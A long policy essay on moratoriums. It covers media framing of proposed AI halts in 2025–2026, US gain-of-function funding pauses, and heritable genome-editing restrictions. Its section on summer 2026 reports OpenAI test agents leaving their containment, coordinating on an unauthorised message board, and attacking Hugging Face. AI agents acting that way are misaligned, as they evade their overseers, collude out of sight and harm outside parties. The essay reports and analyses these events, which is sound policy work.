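Suppose a search finds 400 articles in one month, and 60 of a random 100 are about a halt. The estimate is then 240 articles, with a margin of error of about 40. If the archive holds 20,000 AI articles for that month, 12 in every 1,000 are about a halt.

Halt stories should be measured as a share of all AI articles because AI coverage has grown since 2023. Coverage has been steadier lately. Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that AI's share of coverage stayed at about 10% from January 2025 to June 2026. Growing interest in AI would therefore not fully explain a large rise in halt stories over those 18 months. The data on 1.1 million articles from 2022 to 2026 in *GenAI Governance Framing in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) would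 be a good starting point for this calculation.

Such a count could show when attention rose, in which outlets, and whether reporters began to quote legislators instead of campaigners, but not what readers believed or why politicians acted. It would also miss much of the coverage. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, mainly because the others were missing or behind paywalls or sign-up pages. Counting television coverage would require a separate archive, like the one Columbia Journalism Review used alongside online news to measure coverage of ChatGPT.

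Software can't yet replace the readers in the third step. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) coded the same kind of coverage by hand and by machine in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*. The machine overestimated the role of politicians because it counted everyone named, including people the article only mentioned. An automated monitor at the OECD filed the Sanders-Casar bill as an "AI Hazard", alongside events in which AI could plausibly cause harm (*US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*). Anyone using that database to test whether hazards lead to legislation would therefore be counting the bill as a hazard.

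### The other "AI moratorium"

In 2025, "AI moratorium" often meant a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, rather than a halt to AI development. It would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI and, as Bullock puts it, "replaced them with essentially nothing", so companies could have kept developing AI with fewer rules. The House passed the measure in May as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

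This episode could distort a keyword count. In a hypothetical example, a search for "AI moratorium" finds 500 articles in June 2025, of which only 10 are about stopping AI development. In October, after the superintelligence statement, it finds 150, of which 120 are. The raw count falls by 70% while coverage of a halt rises twelvefold.

The effect on politicians' recorded positions would be worse. A coder who took the phrase literally would record 99 senators as voting against an AI moratorium, including Bernie Sanders, who announced a ban on superintelligence fourteen months later. Many AI safety advocates also opposed the 2025 moratorium, so the coder would count some of the people most sympathetic to a halt as opponents of one.

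Excluding every article that mentions state laws would also remove many reports on the federal AI bills of 2026. The word "slowdown" is unreliable too. In the analysis by Anthis and colleagues, it clustered with words about US-China relations and geopolitics, so many of the articles that used it were probably about trade or the economy. A researcher has to read at least a sample of the articles.

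### Three moments compared

The *Financial Times*, quoted by Nerlich, described the signatories of the March 2023 letter as "eminent individuals from academia, politics, and the tech industry". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) presented both sides six months after the letter. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, by then spoke of "slowing down" AI. Entrepreneur Reid Hoffman accused the people who wrote it of "virtue signaling", while other critics said that the signatories had exaggerated what AI could do. Neither objection concerns what would happen if the labs paused. The article also quoted Britain's deputy prime minister, but about an upcoming safety summit.

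Axios wrote that the letter had failed to achieve its immediate goal but "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". That is plausible, but ChatGPT had come out only four months earlier and may have frightened people even without the letter.

Coverage of the October 2025 statement often led with famous names. Bloomberg's headline put Prince Harry before Geoffrey Hinton. The news summary *FLI Urges Pause; Industry Issues Responsible AI Guidance* listed Harry and Meghan among the signatories and repeated the Future of Life Institute's own polling. It also described the demand as "a pause or prohibition", though the two are quite different. Celebrity headlines bring attention, but they are weak evidence of whether journalists thought the proposal had a chance.

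By September 2026, reporters had a legislative proposal to cover. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported the Sanders-Casar plan neutrally and quoted the sponsors' line about "AI oligarchs". It also said that Sanders had introduced the bill, although his office was still calling it "forthcoming", so using the headline to date the introduction would put it nearly three weeks too early. In TIME, Perrigo linked the American and British bills to growing fears of AI "escaping human control", which is how the sponsors described the problem.

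The press also covered critics, some of whom accepted more of the case for a halt than Hoffman had. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Sanders had cited in support, replied that pausing immediately would increase the risk of an AI takeover. He would support a later pause to make sure that AI systems were well monitored and aligned before they began to build much stronger successors. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) put Patel's question, "Pause to do what?", in the same headline as Sanders's demand.

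Nine days after Sanders's announcement, coverage shifted to the chief executives. Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed with Dario Amodei on the need for a slower pace. Their support brought a lot of attention. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a commercial analysis of 12,000 articles from 2025, found that Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Musk 27%, compared with 4% for Amodei. The executives endorsed pacing, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that they agreed with Sanders.

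Opinion pages published several arguments for stronger action. Andrea Miotti (2026) made ControlAI's case in TIME, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. An outside contributor wrote *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026) for the Bangor Daily News. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) criticised Amodei for not going far enough in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. By publishing such pieces, editors accept that a view deserves a hearing, but they don't endorse it.

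A publication would normally endorse a halt through its editorial board, and no major newspaper's board appears to have done so. *When the creators of Artificial Intelligence ask for time* (2026), an editorial by the board of the small Lebanese news site Ya Libnan, responds to the AI leaders' warnings by calling for enforceable safeguards rather than a halt.

On this evidence, a ban on superintelligence had entered the sphere of legitimate controversy by September 2026. But the evidence is only a handful of articles, and a proper count might show that many outlets ignored or ridiculed the bills.

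### What happened in the summer of 2026

The most important incident involved AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing them in July on systems it meant to keep off the internet. About 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorised message board and exchanged roughly 70,000 messages in a week, according to a report by independent testing groups. About 700 then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, which also said that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged similar incidents.

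Sanders (2026) opened *Pause AI Development NOW* with two of the agents' messages, "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice final now", presenting them as if soldiers had said them before revealing that the speakers were machines. The messages don't prove that the agents had feelings or a plan to take over. But very few software failures produce lines like these, and they gave campaigners a story that people could repeat without understanding computer security.

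Other events kept the subject in the news. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities, and in June the government restricted a related model. In September, an Anthropic employee resigned over safety concerns a few days before Amodei published his call for a slowdown.

### Did the incidents cause the shift?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm is concentrated in one place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time. An oil spill is a standard example. Focusing events help groups that want change because those groups can point to something that has actually happened.

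The OpenAI incident fits most of this definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that greater harm was possible. The publicity was less sudden, because people learned of the breach in July and of its strangest details only when the investigators reported. This gave campaigners two rounds of news to use.

There is good evidence that the incident influenced what politicians and executives did next. Sanders centred his argument for a ban on it, and Amodei cited it when calling for a slowdown. Sanders and Casar also announced their bill before publishing its text, which may mean they hurried to use the attention.

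But the shift had started before July. On 5 June, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have a way to pause AI development (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development as risks grow*). The company was not asking for an actual pause.

New models are the strongest rival explanation. Bullock dates the "remarkable shift" in AI policy to the announcement of Mythos in April. The White House, which had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, then ordered a voluntary program to test models for hacking ability before release. Senior officials considered mandatory licensing, and Lori Trahan said Mythos had motivated her to support a federal AI safety bill. All of this came before July, but it led to proposals for testing and licensing, while the demand in Congress for a ban came after the agents escaped. Mythos seems to explain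 official interest in regulation better than it explains support for a halt.

Organised campaigning explains where the proposals came from. ControlAI wrote Alex Sobel's bill after a long lobbying effort, so Sobel might well have introduced it in 2026 without any incident. In Kingdon's terms, campaigners had prepared a solution and the incident supplied a vivid problem. Campaigning alone does not easily explain why the chief executives of rival companies endorsed a slowdown within a day of each other, after most of them had ignored similar demands for years.

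Fear of losing jobs may have made voters more receptive, but it doesn't explain the timing, since Americans' overall concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and June 2026. A ban on superintelligence, at least as Sanders described it in public, would also leave in use most of the AI that already threatens jobs. People can worry about both job losses and extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that stories about extinction don't draw attention away from present-day problems.

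Data center costs explain a different part of the shift. Towns began banning data center construction almost a year before the OpenAI incident, and their residents' complaints explain very little of the support for banning superintelligence.

So the incidents probably led people to demand a ban sooner and gave them a better argument for it, but the proposals already existed. Counting the stories by week could test this. If stories about a halt jumped in July and August, before any politician had proposed a ban, the incident drove the attention. If they jumped only in September, reporters were mainly following Sanders and Amodei. That would fit the research reviewed in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), in which coverage of generative AI peaked around both technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

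AI's leaders were still in the opinion pages five months after the focusing event, although attention to such events usually fades. In early December, Newsday ran the column *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026) with a photo caption that described these leaders as "begging the government to put limits on them".

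## How gain-of-function research was paused, reopened and restricted again

The US government has twice stopped funding gain-of-function research because it feared an accident, in 2014 and in 2025. Neither halt required a mass movement or an act of Congress. The first ended after three years, and officials are still working out the rules that will replace the second.

Gain-of-function research alters infectious agents or toxins in ways that increase their ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. Scientists use it to predict how viruses may evolve and design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. Microbiologists also use the term for any genetic change to what an organism does, and the American Society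 for Microbiology calls the worrying experiments "an extremely small subset" of the field, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Much of the argument has therefore been about which experiments count as gain-of-function research.

### The flu researchers stop for a year

In late 2011, scientists announced they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. A US advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of the papers, and a *New York Times* editorial argued that the work should never have been done. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers published a letter promising to stop such experiments for 60 days so governments and the public could discuss them.

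The pause lasted a year. The researchers could impose it themselves because few laboratories did this work and the leading ones had signed. They were also under pressure, since governments might have imposed something worse.

US officials used the time to write rules. Under a policy of 29 March 2012, they could classify a dangerous project or end its funding if milder measures were not enough (FAS, 2012). The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, but those with American funding had to wait for US rules, which followed on 21 February (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) described the new funding requirements as a direct response to the controversy and reported that some advocates of tougher oversight were unhappy.

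### Three accidents and a funding pause

In the summer of 2014, three mistakes at federal laboratories became public within weeks, though nobody fell ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax. One of its laboratories had also contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

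None of these mistakes happened in gain-of-function research, but they made it much harder to argue that the best laboratories would never let a dangerous virus escape. In July, a few hundred scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group called for a halt to experiments that might create a pandemic virus until someone had properly assessed the risks. Other scientists formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, which argued that such work was safe and necessary. The public was barely involved, and no pollster appears to have asked Americans about a pause in 2012 or 2014.

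In September, the Obama administration first tried a milder measure, requiring universities to check their own projects on 15 pathogens or lose federal money. The rules would not take effect for a year. AP's *US issues new rules for university germ research* linked them to the bird flu controversy. Officials had looked at a few hundred such projects and found that only a handful needed special attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*.

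Less than a month later, on 17 October, the White House announced a pause in new government funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. Agency heads could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security, and most tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue. Officials also asked researchers who already had funding, from any source, to stop voluntarily.

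The pause had no end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy on the research, which made it a conditional moratorium. Two and a half years earlier, officials had gained a policy for ending funding of individual projects. In this case, that conditional limit did not prevent a general halt, although the government imposed the halt through its ordinary control over its grants and did not need the earlier policy.

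### What the three years bought

NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a review framework. A department panel would examine proposals likely to create an especially dangerous pathogen and consider, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question. The change was hardly partisan, since the Obama White House had written the guidance for such reviews in its last days and the first Trump administration put it into practice.

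Defenders of the pause can point to the work done during it. The National Academies held two public meetings, a consulting firm wrote a long assessment of risks and benefits, and the government's biosecurity advisers published recommendations in 2016. The advisers concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Officials would have had less reason to finish this work if the grants had continued.

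The resulting framework was fairly weak, though. The department reviewed only three projects in its first years and kept the panel's members secret. It also approved two bird flu projects without announcing it, which journalists revealed in 2019. The pause gave officials three years to write better rules, but the process they produced satisfied few of the people who had asked for one.

Critics of the pause argued that it stalled useful work. It initially stopped 21 NIH projects, including some meant to help test treatments for MERS, a disease then killing people in the Middle East. NIH eventually exempted ten of the 21. The exemptions limited the harm, but they suggest that the original definition of the research to be paused was too broad.

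A more serious objection is that the pause applied only to people who wanted American grants. Companies and foreign laboratories could continue with their own money. Nobody knows how much work moved, and some probably stopped altogether because this kind of research is expensive and had lost its largest funder. But if the aim was to prevent a pandemic, the laboratories that the pause didn't cover were just as dangerous.

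### Covid reopens the dispute

The pandemic made the technical argument over gain-of-function research political. Some people suspected that the coronavirus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where the US had helped fund studies that altered distantly related bat viruses. In 2016, NIH had decided that the funding pause then in effect did not cover this work. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused officials of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. They replied that the experiments did not meet the government's definition, so the dispute was partly about a definition that NIH had applied to its own grants.

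The origin of the virus remained disputed, but by early 2023 about two thirds of Americans thought it had probably come from a Chinese laboratory, according to YouGov. That figure doesn't measure support for restricting research. Paul introduced several bills to create an independent agency that would review risky projects before they got federal money, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Another Republican senator, Roger Marshall, wanted to stop federal grants for such research on viruses. Congress passed neither proposal, but in a December 2022 spending law it required the White House to review its policies on dangerous pathogens.

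Some scientists wanted an independent agency, while others warned that strict rules would stifle valuable research without making anyone safer (SEJ, 2024, reposting a *New York Times* report). In May 2024, the Biden administration published new rules that covered more pathogens and more kinds of experiment. They were narrower than a proposal from the year before (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024, a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of US policy who had helped organise the Cambridge Working Group, gave them an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). His main complaint was that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

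The 2024 rules required more review but did not stop the research. They were to take effect a year later, in May 2025.

### The 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to start. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. The change came from what Kingdon called the politics stream rather than from a new accident or outbreak. The new president and many of his appointees already believed that the research had caused the pandemic or could cause another.

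The order divided even the people who wanted restrictions. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of the research, called it a "major step", while others were disappointed that it did not ban funding outright, according to Reason (2025). Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Several other experts said its wording was so vague that it might stop low-risk studies with large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

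In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave researchers less than two weeks to identify affected projects themselves. NIH suspended 40 projects in July. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The 2014 pause had covered only three viruses, so this halt was much broader from the start.

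The White House missed its deadline by more than ten months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, permanently bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. If a project only might have such an outcome, an independent federal body has to review it first. Violators could lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. In the statement *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on the research.

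The ban still applies only to federally funded research. Universities and institutes that take federal life sciences funding must report similar projects funded in other ways, but they may continue them. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping the research nationwide would take "additional statutory action", which only Congress can provide.

Reactions resembled those of 2025. The microbiologists' society warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research, 虎嗅网 reported. Lipsitch thought the vague wording could make the policy anything "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky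 Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The suspended projects are apparently still paused in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps them paused until the review body exists and agencies have published guidance. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes whose latest entry is from 16 November, shows the guidance as still pending, so it is unclear whether NIH met the deadline. The policy is also inconsistent, since its introduction gives agencies 180 days, which would run until mid-January 2027.

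Delay seems normal for this order. A companion policy on screening purchases of synthetic DNA came out on 5 November, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

### From stage 1 to stage 7, twice

The table shows acceptance-scale scores for one proposal, a halt to US federal funding for gain-of-function research. The researchers' voluntary pause does not count toward the scores because no government had adopted it as a rule.

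| Period | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Experts argue over the research in major media, and flu researchers pause voluntarily | 1 |
| 2013 to September 2014 | Research resumes under new funding conditions | 1 |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | The White House pauses new funding for work on three viruses | 7 |
| 2018 to 2020 | Officials review projects one at a time | 1 |
| 2021 to April 2025 | Republicans in Congress propose stopping the grants | At least 3 |
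| May 2025 to July 2026 | A presidential order suspends funding | 7 |
| Since July 2026 | The suspension continues, and a permanent funding ban awaits guidance | 7 for the suspension, 6 for the ban |

In 2014 the proposal went from stage 1 to stage 7 without a bill, a party platform or any visible public demand. A few hundred scientists had asked for a stop three months earlier. The 2023 pause letter on AI had far more signatures, but no government acted on it. The scientists were helped by a recent series of accidents and by a government that could grant their request by withholding its own money.

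No law required the gain-of-function pause, so officials could end it with an announcement, and a later president could impose a new one the same way. A future administration could likewise end the 2026 ban with an announcement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a future administration can also revise the DNA screening policy.

### What carries over to AI

A ban on federal grants stopped this research, but a similar ban would hardly affect frontier AI because private investors and customers pay for most of its development. A president would need powers over the companies themselves, such as the export controls on Anthropic's models, and companies can challenge those powers in court more easily than a scientist can demand a grant.

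Opposition to an AI halt would also be much stronger. The 2014 pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the scientists who ran them had no super PAC. Few people thought the United States would lose global standing if another country studied bird flu first. AI companies have far more money and many more customers, and members of both parties are persuaded by the argument that a halt would let China get ahead.

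Other features of the research pauses apply better to AI. A pause that lasts until new rules exist can easily last longer than its sponsors planned. The 2014 pause ran for 38 months, and the 2025 suspension has lasted 19 months so far, although its drafters expected a new policy within four. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill could overrun by more, because it depends on a federal department that does not exist yet. NIH and the White House already had offices and decades of practice, going back to the recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace those guidelines.

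Who applies the definition would matter for AI too. NIH judged whether its own grants in Wuhan met the definition, and since 2025 researchers have had to assess their own projects first. AI companies would have an even stronger reason to decide that a new model fell just below the threshold. That is a good argument for the outside evaluators that several of the 2026 bills would require.

The least certain lesson is that a disaster may be more likely to lead to a halt when its cause is known. The accidents of 2014 harmed nobody and led to a halt within about four months. Covid killed millions of people, but the next federal halt came more than five years after the pandemic began, partly because nobody could prove where the virus had come from. The Hugging Face incident is more like the accidents of 2014, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack. If the cause of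 an AI disaster were disputed, the parties might not agree on what to stop.

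## The moratorium debate over heritable human genome editing

The two American halts on gain-of-function research applied only to people who took federal money. Heritable genome editing changes DNA in a way that children inherit, and most countries with rules on it forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, regardless of who pays. In the United States, the prohibition depends on a clause in an annual spending law, and the current law expires on 11 December 2026.

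### Patients, embryos and pregnancies

Doctors already use tools such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point, to edit patients' genes in the cells of organs such as the liver. US regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. If an edit goes wrong, the patient's children are unlikely to inherit the mistake. But they don't inherit the cure either, so treated patients can still pass on the original mutation, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

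Editing an embryo can change every cell in the future person's body, including those that make eggs or sperm. A successful edit could permanently remove a disease from a family, but a mistake could pass to every later generation. The hardest technical problem is mosaicism, in which the edit works in some cells and fails or goes wrong in others. Clinics can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they could approve an embryo with serious faults in its other cells. In 2020 a commission of American and British academies found it "difficult to envision" a way to check every cell, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

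A law can ban all editing of human embryos, or it can allow editing in the laboratory and ban only pregnancies, as Britain's does. In 2016 the British regulator let the biologist Kathy Niakan edit embryos for research. For three decades, the United States Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, but scientists may use private money. In June 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported editing embryos with a newer and more precise tool. A Czech institute, a Korean fund, an American foundation and the testing company Genomic Prediction paid for the work, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

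Most calls for a moratorium have covered only the use of heritable editing to start a pregnancy, so scientists can study whether editing is safe without putting a child at risk. AI has no equally safe stopping point. A halt on training would also stop much of the safety research, and models can do harm before release, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Restraint and a budget clause in 2015

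In March 2015, amid rumours that Chinese scientists had edited human embryos, two groups of researchers published appeals. One group, writing in *Nature*, asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. The other, which included Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, wrote in *Science* and asked only that nobody use the technique to make babies. The Chinese scientists published their experiment the following month. They had used embryos that could not have developed into babies.

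The first international summit on the subject, held in Washington that December, sided with the second group. Its organisers wrote that starting a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. HOWRB's *After China's gene-edited baby debacle, CRISPR scientists want a moratorium* (2019) notes that they stopped short of using the word "moratorium". Eleven years later, the conditions for embryo editing remain unmet. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions, and neither document names anyone to decide when they have been met.

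Many other organisations published statements over the next few years. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviewed them and found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being, but only some favoured a moratorium.

Congress acted more quickly, passing a spending law in the same month as the summit with a short clause, or rider, named after Robert Aderholt, a Republican representative from Alabama. Before testing an unapproved drug on people, a company needs an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider bars the FDA from acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. Under the latest version, any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin.

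The rider prevents the FDA from approving a trial even if the agency is convinced that the method is safe. But it creates no new crime, and it expires with the spending law that contains it.

### The births of 2018

On 26 November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to protect the girls from HIV, which their father carried. A court later revealed that a third child had been born. The medical case was weak, because clinics already had ways to stop a father from passing on the virus.

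China had prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, but only through guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws. The court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) notes that the government also changed the law. Implanting an edited embryo has been a specific offence in China since 2021.

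Within days of the first known violation, the summit's organisers called the risks too great to permit trials. But they added that "it is time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials", according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

### A dispute over the word "moratorium"

In March 2019, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, asked governments to declare that they would allow no pregnancies involving heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could permit particular uses once it had given public notice and held a debate. Its 18 authors included two CRISPR pioneers, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The proposal did not cover laboratory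 research or the treatment of patients, as The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains.

Eric Lander, the lead author, thought the world already had a moratorium and that "we shouldn't be afraid to call it a moratorium". Doudna criticised the proposal. *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reports that the heads of two American academies and Britain's Royal Society responded in *Nature* by announcing an international commission. They also welcomed a new World Health Organization committee on standards.

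The two camps agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet, but they differed on the default. Under a moratorium, editing stays forbidden until a government decides to allow it. A "pathway" lists what researchers must prove, and once they have proved it, a regulator would find it hard to refuse. In 2020 the commission set out the conditions under which a country might permit a first use.

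Neither side of the moratorium debate persuaded the other, and the practical position on heritable editing hardly changed. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers again found the evidence of safety insufficient and said that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not been concluded.

On 27 May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). This is twice as long as the period suggested in 2019. ISCT (2025) cited safety, the lack of ethical consensus, the small number of people who would benefit, and the rapid improvement of other treatments. The call has no legal force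 and is meant to guide national legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

These organisations know the science well, but they also have an interest in the outcome. The Alliance represents companies that treat patients, and a disaster with an edited baby could damage the reputation of all gene therapy. Successful embryo editing might also take some of those companies' future customers. This interest doesn't make the organisations' safety argument wrong, and independent academies had reached much the same conclusion.

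In August 2026, Smith and Hunt, in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued against any use of embryo editing for "at least the next 10 years". That period would run until at least 2036, rather than 2035.

### Start-ups, investors and opinion polls

The three bodies repeated their call in November 2025, after news reports about companies that wanted to normalise heritable editing (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). That summer, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had announced that her company, then called Manhattan Project, would try to edit embryos to prevent disease. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to announce such plans publicly. Some observers expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules, since it favoured deregulation and fertility treatment.

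At least two other start-ups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, invested in Preventive. Tie's first company closed in March 2026. Her co-founder blamed disagreements over a separate Cayman Islands entity with the same name, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Tie immediately started another company, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. By September it was testing its method on cells in New York (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

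The companies' medical argument is fairly weak in rich countries. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can create several embryos and implant one without the mutation. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, based on 19 disorders, that such couples probably have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. Sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, may have thousands of such couples.

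Some supporters of heritable editing openly want to use it for enhancement. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry showed a slide reading "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement" and suggested that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. One of the organisers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, thinks AI is likely to destroy the world and hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing that. But intelligence depends on a very large number of genes, and many experts doubt that editing could raise it much.

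At least one country's guidelines have also become more ambiguous. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, which critics read as permission, although an existing national law appears to forbid it. Some scientists have privately changed their minds too. In a column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist reported having begun to hear from researchers who wanted a more liberal approach but were mostly too timid to say so publicly. If many researchers hold this view, the scientific consensus is weaker than official statements suggest.

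In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of them called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The treatment depends on the research, so many people must have approved of the goal while rejecting the means. A group led by Sam Riedijk, a psychologist who studies public views of embryo editing, found that earlier studies had drawn mostly on highly educated, white participants. Pollsters do not appear to have asked about the moratorium itself, so its long duration is poor evidence that the public supports it.

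### What the prohibition rests on

Many countries already regulated fertility clinics or embryo research when CRISPR arrived, so they could prohibit edited babies without passing a new law. *Legal reflections* cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned the practice by law, four banned it through guidelines, nine had ambiguous rules, and the United States was classed as "restrictive".

One treaty, the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, prohibits heritable changes. About 30 European countries have ratified it, but Britain, Germany, the United States and China have not. A wider treaty would be hard to negotiate because countries disagree about embryos, disability and the purpose of medicine. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting rules as a diverse landscape with gaps and grey areas. Relying on national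 laws let governments avoid negotiating a wider treaty, but it leaves nobody responsible for responding if a country decides to allow editing.

The table scores two separate proposals on the acceptance scale in late 2026.

| Proposal | Where | What it rests on | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pregnancies with edited embryos | United States | A budget clause that Congress renews every year | 7 |
| No pregnancies with edited embryos | Britain | An act of Parliament | 7 |
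| No pregnancies with edited embryos | China | Guidelines, and criminal law since 2021 | 7 |
| A ten-year moratorium agreed between countries | Worldwide | A statement by three professional bodies | 1 |

The American rule, a rider on annual spending bills, has survived for eleven years under three presidents, though it looks the most fragile. The House passed its 2027 version on 4 June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). By September, Congress had finished none of the 12 spending bills for fiscal 2027, so it passed a stopgap that continues existing funding until 11 December (Marcia Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Congress will probably renew the rider in the next spending law, because copying last year's text takes little effort and few members want to be known for allowing designer babies.

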